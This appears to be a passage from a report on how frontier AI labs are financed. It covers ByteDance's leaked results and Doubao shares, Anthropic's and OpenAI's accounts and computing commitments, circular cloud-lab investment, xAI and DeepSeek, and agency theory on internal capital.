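ByteDance isn't listed on a stock market, so unlike the other four companies, it doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts. It owns TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Its research unit, Seed, trains the models behind Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China. Almost everything outsiders know about ByteDance's finances comes from people who have seen its figures and talked to journalists.

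### What Douyin and TikTok earn

ByteDance's revenue was $120 billion in the first half of 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Meta's was $117 billion in the same six months. ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which relies on three people who knew the results.

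Most of the revenue still comes from Douyin, which sells advertising and takes a share of purchases in its online shops. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that overseas businesses, mainly TikTok, supplied more than 30% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 25% in 2024. Shoppers bought almost $100 billion of goods through TikTok Shop in 2025, but most of that money went to merchants. If ByteDance kept, say, 10%, it would have received about $10 billion.

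TikTok's American business got new owners in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of a joint venture that handles American users' data, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation. But ByteDance still controls the companies that run TikTok's advertising and shopping in the United States, so much of that income should remain available for AI.

The deal does have costs. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a forecast that the venture would squeeze ByteDance's profit margin in the short term. Yang reports in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* that the company warned shareholders of extra compliance costs abroad. ByteDance hasn't disclosed how it shares American profits with the other owners, so outsiders can't work out how much it gave up. Overseas revenue kept growing faster than Chinese revenue after the deal, and TikTok is expanding its American shopping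 business, which suggests the loss of revenue was small.

### How reliable the figures are

Leaked figures can be checked against each other. *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) gives a net profit of $33 billion for 2024. At the 21% margin that 凤凰网科技 gives for that year, revenue was about $157 billion. In 2025, Chinese revenue grew by about 20% and overseas revenue by almost 50%, which brings total revenue to about $200 billion. That is consistent with the $120 billion for the first half of 2026.

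The leaked figures are therefore probably genuine. But they may all come from the same shareholder documents, in which case their agreement shows only that the journalists copied them correctly.

Estimates of the whole company's value vary much more. ByteDance regularly buys back shares from staff and investors at a price it sets. In 2025 it offered American staff a price that valued the company at $312 billion. By then three of its large investors, SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, had valued it at more than $400 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*. As the buyer, ByteDance has a reason to prefer a low price, and people who hold shares in a private company have few other places to sell them.

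Executives occasionally comment on the leaks, usually to correct a damaging one. They know the real numbers but seldom give any.

### The 2025 profit

In April 2026 several Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025. Lv's source blamed heavy spending on AI in the second half of the year, and Lv estimated the profit at about $9 billion.

According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, replied publicly that changes in preferred stock and option costs were the main cause, and that without them both revenue and profit had grown. The Standard reports that he named these items alongside rising investment, without ranking them. He agreed that the operating margin had fallen in the second half, because Douyin's shopping business was growing more slowly and new businesses cost more. He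 did not deny the 70% figure in either account.

Preferred shares give investors rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if someone buys the company. Under international accounting rules, a company often has to treat them as a debt and revalue them every year. When the company becomes more valuable, so do its preferred shares, and the company records their increase in value as an expense.

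Suppose a company would otherwise report a profit of $35 billion, and its investors hold preferred shares worth $100 billion. If those shares rise 25% in value, the company records the $25 billion increase as an expense and reports a profit of $10 billion. The expense uses no cash, so the company has as much to spend on chips as before.

With staff options, by contrast, a company estimates their value when it grants them and spreads that cost over the years staff must work to earn them. If it has promised to pay staff in cash, it records a further expense whenever the share price rises. It spends cash only when it pays staff or buys back their shares. As at Alibaba and Tencent, a profit figure that leaves out this pay overstates what the company earns. Leaving out changes in the value of preferred shares is more reasonable, because they concern how investors divide the company, not what its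 apps earn.

ByteDance hasn't published the size of either item, and Li had an interest in making the results look better. But the later leak about 2026 supports his account. If profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, it was between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. ByteDance would then have had to lose $11 billion to $13 billion in the second half to end the year with a profit of $9 billion.

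Higher AI spending can't plausibly explain such a loss. Revenue grew from about $92 billion in the first half to $108 billion in the second, so expenses would have had to rise by almost $50 billion in six months. ByteDance's capital expenditure for all of 2025 was about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion), which depreciation spreads over several years. Either the company recorded a very large accounting charge late in the year, or the two leaks use different definitions of profit.

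AI spending reduced profit by much less than the headlines implied. If ByteDance had kept its margin from the first half of 2025, it would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, or $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did. That gap is a better measure of AI's effect than the 70% fall, but it is still rough because it also includes higher costs elsewhere and perhaps more changes in the value of shares.

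### A spending plan that kept growing

ByteDance's reported capital expenditure plan for 2026 roughly tripled in eight months. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) relays the first figure from the *Financial Times*. Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reports the second, and 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) relays the third from Bloomberg.

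| When reported | Capital expenditure for 2026 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan, including 85 billion for AI chips | 23 billion |
| May 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan | 30 billion |
| August 2026 | Up to about 470 billion yuan, under discussion | 70 billion |

Feng's sources attributed the increase in May to a growing commitment to AI and higher memory chip prices. They also said that Chinese chips would take a larger share of the budget. Higher prices can hardly explain why the figure then more than doubled by August, but a better supply of chips might. The *Financial Times*' sources had said in December that ByteDance would spend far more if it could get more advanced chips.

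The reports don't quite match. Bloomberg's sources described $70 billion as more than twice the 2025 total, but it is more than three times the $21 billion that the *Financial Times* reported. One 2025 total may include leased equipment or overseas projects that the other leaves out.

ByteDance has also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good. These discussions came before the new American chip controls of November 2026, which led Alibaba to reconsider its own target. ByteDance may not be able to buy everything it has budgeted for.

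### Borrowing and buying back shares

If ByteDance earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its profit for the year would be $40 billion. Its operating cash flow is probably higher than its profit, but $70 billion of capital expenditure would probably still far exceed that cash flow.

A group of banks agreed in September to lend ByteDance $29.6 billion for general corporate purposes. The company had asked for $20 billion and raised the amount after banks offered more than $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) adds that the loan lasts three years, with a possible extension to five. The initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above a standard American overnight rate, compared with 0.85 points on the company's earlier offshore borrowing. The lower rate saves about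 $50 million a year.

The low rate also strongly suggests that the banks didn't think ByteDance's main businesses were in trouble, despite the reported 70% fall in its 2025 profit. Banks presumably examine a borrower's accounts before lending it billions, and these banks offered ByteDance better terms only five months after the fall was reported.

ByteDance also raised $6 billion by selling Moonton, its main games company. It plans to spend up to $6 billion buying back shares at a price that values the company at about $400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. Alphabet and Meta stopped their buybacks as their AI spending grew. ByteDance is less free to stop, because its investors can't sell on a stock market when they want cash. One investor told the *Financial Times* that being private nevertheless lets ByteDance invest more aggressively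 than Alibaba or Tencent.

### Promoting Doubao through Douyin

Some of ByteDance's support for its lab never appears as a payment. Douyin can show its users advertisements for Doubao without being paid, but it then can't sell that space to another advertiser.

Suppose Douyin shows a Doubao advertisement a billion times, and other advertisers would have paid 20 yuan for every thousand views. ByteDance gives up 20 million yuan in revenue. Its accounts would show slightly lower advertising revenue and no marketing expense for Doubao. An independent start-up would have to pay 20 million yuan in cash for the same advertising. If nobody else wanted the space, the promotion would cost ByteDance nothing, although it would be worth as much to Doubao.

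ByteDance doesn't publish how much space Doubao gets, so outsiders can't measure this subsidy. Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to the research firm QuestMobile, but outsiders can't tell how many came from Douyin. A large sister app can't be the only reason for Doubao's popularity, because Tencent owns WeChat and its managers were still disappointed by their own chatbot, Yuanbao.

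Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, costs far more to run than it earns. *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？* (字母榜, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet LatePost that Doubao had more than 200 million daily users but earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commission on shopping. An estimate for May put its costs at tens of millions of yuan a day. At 30 million, for example, each daily user costs about 0.15 yuan a day and brings in less than 0.005. The estimate is based on the prices ByteDance charges outside customers for its models, so the true cost could be quite different.

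In May, Doubao began testing subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan a month. LatePost also reported that ByteDance had started moving resources from consumer products to business customers after some executives visited Anthropic.

The lab and the apps share engineers and equipment too. In July ByteDance merged the product teams of Doubao and Feishu, its office software (TechNode, *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams*, 2026). Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells Seed's models to companies, which brings in revenue and shows engineers how the models perform in everyday work. Douyin and TikTok also hold a huge amount of video, which could help train Seedance, Seed's video generator. Outsiders don't know how much of it Seed uses, so they can only guess at its value.

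### Shares in Doubao

In October 2025 ByteDance began giving some Seed staff "Doubao shares", whose price follows the value of its AI business rather than the whole company. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2026 that these were the first ByteDance shares tied to a single unit, according to Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026).

Doubao shares are virtual shares: they give staff a claim on ByteDance whose value follows a price the company sets. ByteDance buys them back from time to time, and first did so in April 2026. Benzinga reports that staff have an option to buy the shares at $13, but a source in Jiemian News' *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* said that there was no formal subscription and that staff could choose to take their year-end bonuses in this form.

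The prices below, in dollars, come from 申妈的朋友圈's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026), 大厂日爆's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) and *豆包，字节的新赔率* (氪研社, 2026).

| | Doubao share | Ordinary ByteDance option |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10.00 | 200.41 |
| April 2026 | 13.08 | 229.50 |
| June 2026 | 14.85 | 235.50 |
| August 2026 | 17.02 | no new price |

Doubao shares gained 70% in less than a year, while ordinary options gained about 18% by June. In August ByteDance increased the grants and let some staff exchange up to 20% or 30% of their pay, depending on rank, for Doubao shares. Most recipients build large models at Seed, and others work on the Doubao app or the cloud platform that runs the models. Seed plans a safety and alignment department, according to Yicai's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*.

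The main purpose of the Doubao options is probably to keep researchers. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed in the year to April 2026, and almost 30 of them went to Tencent. A researcher with ordinary ByteDance options gains little from a breakthrough at Seed, because Douyin and TikTok make up so much of the company's value. A start-up can offer a much larger share of the gain. Li Liang has said publicly that Seed's technical staff receive cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options, and that some could make hundreds of millions of yuan over four years if the business does well enough.

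ByteDance uses the shares to pay staff as if the lab were a separate business, but they reveal little about the lab's finances. ByteDance hasn't published how many shares exist or how it sets their price, so outsiders can't calculate what it thinks the lab is worth. No outside investor has agreed to the price either. ByteDance funds the buybacks, so much of the reward for working on AI ultimately comes from Douyin's advertisers and shoppers.

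字母榜 suggests that an internal price could be a step towards a spin-off. Kuaishou, a rival video company, said in May that it was considering a reorganisation of Kling, its video-generation business, possibly with outside money. But Kling's March sales were equivalent to almost $500 million a year, while the Doubao app was earning less than $55 million a year. A separate Doubao would also need contracts for computing and for promotion on Douyin, which it could hardly afford at market prices unless ByteDance or new investors kept covering its losses.

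## OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs that raise their own money

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their models, so investors and lenders have to cover the costs that customers don't. But much of that money comes from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the labs spend a good deal of it on computing from those same companies.

### Funding rounds, loans and computing contracts

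A new lab usually starts by selling shares in a series of funding rounds. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The valuation includes the new money, so the buyers got about 6.7% of the company (65/965), and the existing owners' percentage stakes shrank.

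These labs must persuade investors again in each funding round. Fast-growing companies often rely on run-rate revenue to do this, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May.

Companies choose how to calculate annualised revenue, so investors can't rely on it too heavily. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, so the $50 billion figure is much easier to believe than the earlier one.

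Some investors prefer convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic this way between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as an expense. This expense made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It used no cash, like the revaluation of ByteDance's preferred shares.

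Labs tend to take on ordinary debt later, because they owe lenders interest whether or not the next model succeeds. Amazon has also given Anthropic a credit facility, which becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing and expires thirty months after Anthropic's stock listing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion. (Augment or its affiliates own Anthropic shares.) In such a lease, other investors pay for the chips and the lab rents them.

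Long-term computing contracts can work much like debt. A lab often gets a lower price by promising to pay for several years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose it can commit to 100 units of computing at $1 each, or rent what it needs at short notice for $1.50 each. Committing saves $50 if the lab needs all 100 units, but costs $25 more if it needs only 50. Committing is cheaper only if the lab needs more than two thirds of the capacity.

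### Anthropic's accounts

The figures below are in billions of dollars. They come from Nolan's two reports on the company's filings, the second of which is *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter amounts are differences between published totals. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

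| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Second | 11.6 | 1.0 | 19% |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Most of it came from charging customers for the amount of text in their requests and the models' answers, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

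Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to short-term computing contracts and matching donations to charity. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under those contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones, and booked $2.0 billion to match its employees' donations. Without the matching expense, which used no cash, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

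Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash and it spent only $0.5 billion on capital expenditure, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

Anthropic needs large reserves mainly because of its purchase commitments and leases, which came to $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Other reports give lower totals because they use earlier dates or count fewer contracts. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, published by KSL, gives a figure from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in total and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount.

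Rijo notes that the $895.4 billion in payments extends over roughly two decades. The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the average payment is $45 billion a year, or about two thirds of that revenue. Payments will probably be above average in the earlier years, so Anthropic needs to keep growing, though perhaps less than one would expect from the total alone.

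Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on computing, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If a rival releases a better model, Anthropic could lose revenue within weeks and still owe most of its computing bill. A platform-funded lab can also end up with idle chips, but its parent's advertisers or shoppers don't leave because of a disappointing model.

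Anthropic plans to replace some of the expensive short-term computing with its own infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. In some cases it will buy the chips and put them in data centres that other companies operate. Its accounts will then look more like Alphabet's or Meta's, with more capital expenditure and depreciation.

The stock listing on 19 November 2026 gave Anthropic much more money. Under the terms Anthropic filed two days earlier, existing shareholders were to sell less than 3% of the shares on offer. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the final offering was 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion. If existing shareholders sold a similarly small part of the final offering, Anthropic raised more than half as much from the listing as it had in all its previous years.

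A listed company can raise money again by selling more shares at the market price, without negotiating a valuation with a small group of investors. But it also has to publish its results every quarter, and bad results can lower the share price so that it has to sell many more shares to raise the same amount.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI isn't publicly listed, so its figures come from documents it gave investors. It had revenue of $10.0 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, so the full operating loss would be around $13.5 billion.

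OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss together imply costs of $20.9 billion. Customers therefore paid for about 48% of its spending, compared with about 30% at Alibaba's lab and nearly all at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss was also much larger than any platform company reports for its lab. Tencent's new AI products lost about $2.3 billion in the same quarter, and even Alphabet's central costs, which cover more than AI, were $7.7 billion.

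OpenAI's losses fell in proportion to its revenue, from $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its sales to businesses doubled and now make up more than half of its revenue. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and said in August that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Advertising, the business that pays for Meta's lab, therefore supplies about a fortieth of OpenAI's total revenue. Even so, the *Journal* judged that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

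OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). At the third-quarter rate of loss, the money would last about eleven quarters. This is a rough estimate, because an operating loss isn't the same as the cash a company uses, and investors in very large rounds often pay in instalments.

OpenAI's computing commitments are less clear than Anthropic's. Sam Altman, its chief executive, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. A few months later, OpenAI reportedly told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the first probably included agreements that OpenAI could still change or abandon. Investors should get a clearer total when OpenAI files for its own listing, which Parekh expects in 2027.

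### Stakes held by the platform companies

*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the stakes the two companies were due to hold after Anthropic's listing. At $83 a share, they were worth more than $300 billion together. The paper gain was about $260 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares generally carry no votes.

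Microsoft has been OpenAI's main corporate backer since 2019. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft said it owned about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. That share has since fallen as new investors have come in. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that OpenAI uses, agreed to invest $30 billion in the same round. If Amazon and Nvidia pay in full, these two suppliers will have provided about two thirds of the $122 billion round.

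The best evidence on how such deals work is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. The FTC used its legal powers to collect internal documents from five companies. Those documents go up to September 2024, and the sums are now far larger. Sean (2026) reports Anthropic's latest commitments in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

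| Partners | Investment in the FTC report | Spending promised by the lab in the FTC report | Spending promised since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion more, in October 2025 |

Anthropic has also promised Microsoft $44.9 billion. It owes all three cloud companies these minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the computing, but pays only as they deliver it.

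In 2024, Amazon's investment in Anthropic was larger than the known minimum that Anthropic had promised to spend with it, but that is no longer true. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion in total, according to Augment, or 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes it. At least 70% has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

### One dollar from a cloud company to a lab and back

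The FTC staff called this kind of arrangement "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a lab, and the lab spends that $1 on computing that costs the cloud company 60 cents to provide. A later funding round then raises the value of the cloud company's stake in the lab to $1.50.

| Step | What the cloud company books | What the lab books |
|---|---|---|
| It buys $1 of new shares in the lab | $1 less cash and a $1 investment; no change in profit | $1 more cash; no revenue |
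| The lab signs a contract for $1 of computing | $1 of future revenue in its backlog | A $1 commitment; no expense yet |
| The lab uses the computing and pays for it | $1 of revenue and 60 cents of costs, so 40 cents of profit | $1 of expense |
| A new round values the shares at $1.50 | A 50-cent gain; no cash | No change |

The cloud company has reported 90 cents of profit but has 60 cents less cash than it started with. In effect, it has bought its shares in the lab with computing. The lab has received $1 of computing and reported a loss of $1. If the cloud company held convertible notes instead of shares, the lab would also have to record the 50-cent increase in their value as an expense.

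These payments can also make free cash flow look better than it should. Buying shares in another company doesn't count as capital expenditure, so the $1 investment doesn't reduce free cash flow, but the same $1 is included when it comes back as revenue. In the example, free cash flow rises by 40 cents while the cloud company's cash falls by 60 cents.

Changes in the value of the shares can far exceed the profit on the computing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which one investor recorded about $50.5 billion of gains on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026. Such gains can also turn into losses. Rijo reports that Alphabet had $10.9 billion of gains on its investments in the third quarter of 2025 and an $8.7 billion loss a year later, though these figures cover all the companies it has invested in.

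Money that Nvidia invests in OpenAI returns to Nvidia less directly. OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Each company records an ordinary sale or purchase, so the connection is harder to see in the accounts.

The revenue is real in the sense that the lab uses the computing, and suppliers have helped customers pay before. But the lab and the cloud company agree on the price of the shares and the price of the computing at around the same time, and each has a reason to set both prices high, because the lab gets a higher valuation and the cloud company gets more revenue. American accounting rules limit this by requiring a company to deduct from its revenue anything it overpays a customer. This rule is hard to enforce when the customer is a private lab whose shares have no market price, though it helps if unconnected investors pay the same price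 in the same round. According to Augment, $15 billion of the $65 billion in Anthropic's May round was money that cloud companies had committed earlier.

A more useful test is whether the lab could pay for its computing from customer revenue alone. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue, so investors must have paid for at least half of them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a year later those costs were 55% of revenue and the business as a whole was bringing in cash. The circular description fitted Anthropic much better in 2025 than it does now. It still fits OpenAI, which spends about twice what its customers pay.

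Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of what the customer pays. If a customer pays $1 and the marketplace keeps 20 cents, a lab can report either $1 of revenue and 20 cents of cost, or 80 cents of revenue. Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's use of the first method inflates its revenue compared with companies that use the second. The choice of method doesn't affect profit, but it makes revenue a poor way to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

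If a lab fails, its cloud partner can lose both the value of its shares in the lab and one of its largest customers. One cloud company judged this risk to be small in an internal document, because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. That would probably work if a single lab got into trouble while demand for AI stayed strong, but much less well if demand fell everywhere.

### What else the cloud companies get

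The cloud companies in the FTC study wanted more than the rise in share value that a financial investor hopes for. One listed a large cloud contract first among its reasons for a partnership. Another had said publicly that separate teams decided on investments and cloud contracts, but the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

The FTC staff removed many names to protect trade secrets, and not every term applied to every partnership. The main ones were:

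- **Share of revenue.** The cloud companies received part of the labs' revenue as well as shares.
- **Equal treatment.** At least one lab couldn't release a model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud.
- **Technology.** Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models or methods. At least one company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.
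- **Information.** One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends at its partner lab. Another document described a partnership as a "crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".
- **Cheaper computing.** Some labs received discounts much larger than certain discounts that the cloud companies advertised to the public.

These terms make it reasonable for a cloud company to make an investment that a pension fund would reject. Google, for example, could recover part of its investment in Anthropic through better chips or a better idea of how many data centres to build. The terms also mean that an independent lab may be helping to fund and inform its competitors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

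FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak partly dissented from the report. Ferguson (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and economic growth in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The staff described the report as an account of the partnerships, not a legal or economic judgement.

Some of the terms have probably weakened since 2024. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider then, but by October 2025 it had given up even the right to match other companies' offers. Anthropic now buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so it depends less on any one of them. But no regulator has published a comparable study of the newer contracts, and Anthropic's filing covers only one lab.

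### xAI and DeepSeek

xAI, Elon Musk's lab, began by raising money from investors and lenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It merged with X, Musk's social network, in 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. SpaceX then listed its own shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. xAI now has a parent with an established business, the Starlink satellite internet service, which can pay some of its bills. Like Meta's shareholders, people who buy SpaceX shares can't invest in the lab separately.

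SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, which agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at data centres that xAI built. InterCapital calculates that the payments could total $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. The deal suggests that xAI had more computing than it could use profitably itself. SpaceX gets a return on chips that might otherwise sit idle, as Alibaba does when it rents computing to other labs.

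DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng founded both, and trading profits paid for DeepSeek's early models. A hedge fund charges its clients a fee and keeps part of their gains. If, for illustration, it manages $10 billion, charges 2% a year and keeps a fifth of a 20% gain, it earns $600 million:

$10 billion × 2% + $10 billion × 20% × 20% = $0.6 billion

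That was probably plenty for DeepSeek at first. In December 2024 it estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. The figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments. If the final run used about a tenth of all research and training compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, all that compute would still have cost less than $60 million.

A hedge fund can't support a lab as large as OpenAI or Anthropic in this way. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so $600 million would have covered less than a week of that spending. Trading profits also vary from year to year, which makes them a risky basis for long computing contracts. But as long as the fund is profitable, a founder who controls both businesses can pay for research without persuading outside investors or finding customers.

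### The listed platforms and the two independent labs compared

Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow shows how far a company's businesses pay for its data centres. A company above 100% has to use savings or outside money. The percentages in the table are for the third quarter of 2026, except Anthropic's, which is for the first half of the year. Anthropic's is low mainly because it rents most of its computing, and rent reduces operating cash flow instead of adding to capital expenditure. Tencent's is very high because it paid for so much computing in advance. Without those prepayments, the figure would be about 73%.

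| Company | Main source of money | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow | Outside money | What it discloses about the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing | About 320% | HK$80 billion of shares in August 2026 | Revenue and adjusted loss of the lab and its apps |
| Tencent | Games, advertising and payments | About 2,500% | Borrowings exceeded cash and deposits by 13.7 billion yuan in September 2026 | Profit with and without new AI products |
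| Alphabet | Search advertising and cloud computing | 121% | $49.5 billion of shares in June 2026; $41.1 billion of shares and debt in the third quarter | Model development costs, combined with some head-office costs |
| Meta | Advertising | About 106% | $24.9 billion of debt in the second quarter of 2026, plus data centre ventures | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | About 12% | $141.1 billion by October 2026, then a listing of about $81 billion | Full accounts, computing commitments and risk factors |
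| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Not published | $122 billion in March 2026 alone | Selected figures; others reach the press from investors |

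## Whether the source of money changes how much risk a lab takes

Frontier labs take a financial risk when they spend money they may never earn back, for example on a data centre that turns out to have too few customers. They take a safety risk when they train or release a model that may do harm. A half-empty data centre can cost shareholders billions of dollars without hurting anyone else, while a cheap change to a chatbot can harm some of its users within days. Sometimes reducing one risk increases the other. A lab that tests a finished model for another six months lowers the safety risk but loses six months of revenue from a model it has already paid for.

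A lab can take a lot of financial risk and little safety risk, or the reverse. Meta, for example, could overspend on chips and still test its chatbots carefully. Even so, people often use evidence about one kind of risk to argue about the other. Economists have studied for decades how the source of money affects financial risk. The evidence on safety risk is mainly individual cases, most of them from a handful of companies.

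### Internal and outside money in corporate finance

Shareholders own a company, but managers decide how it spends its cash. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to let a company grow beyond the size that is best for shareholders, because growth gives managers more power and usually more pay. The temptation is strongest when the company has cash left after funding every project that should earn more than the cost of the money. Managers can spend this surplus without having to convince lenders or new shareholders that a project is worthwhile.

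Jensen called the surplus "free cash flow", but his measure differs from the one companies report. Meta's reported free cash flow has turned negative because the company spends so much on data centres. If some of those data centres were never likely to pay for themselves, Meta had free cash flow in Jensen's sense and wasted it.

Jensen's main evidence came from American oil companies, which became very rich when oil prices rose in the 1970s. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 leading companies in a business magazine's survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration even though, by the estimates he cites, each dollar spent often produced less than 90 cents of value. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker. Jensen ranks such purchases among the least successful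 of the decade.

Jensen thought borrowing was a useful discipline because interest payments leave managers with less cash to spend. He thought it mattered less for fast-growing companies with good projects and no surplus cash, because they regularly have to raise money from investors, who can judge each new plan. Independent labs fit that description, and Alphabet and Alibaba partly fit it now that they sell shares to pay for AI.

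A head office can also use internal money well. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, pointed out that, unlike a bank, it can take money from one project and give it to another, which he called "winner-picking". Suppose two divisions have $50 million each, and every dollar invested returns $1.40 in one and $1.10 in the other. Without a transfer, they end up with $125 million in total. If head office moves all the money to the better division, and its returns hold up, the total rises to $140 million. Stein's model implies that this can work best when head office oversees a small and focused set of projects, presumably because it can then judge them properly.

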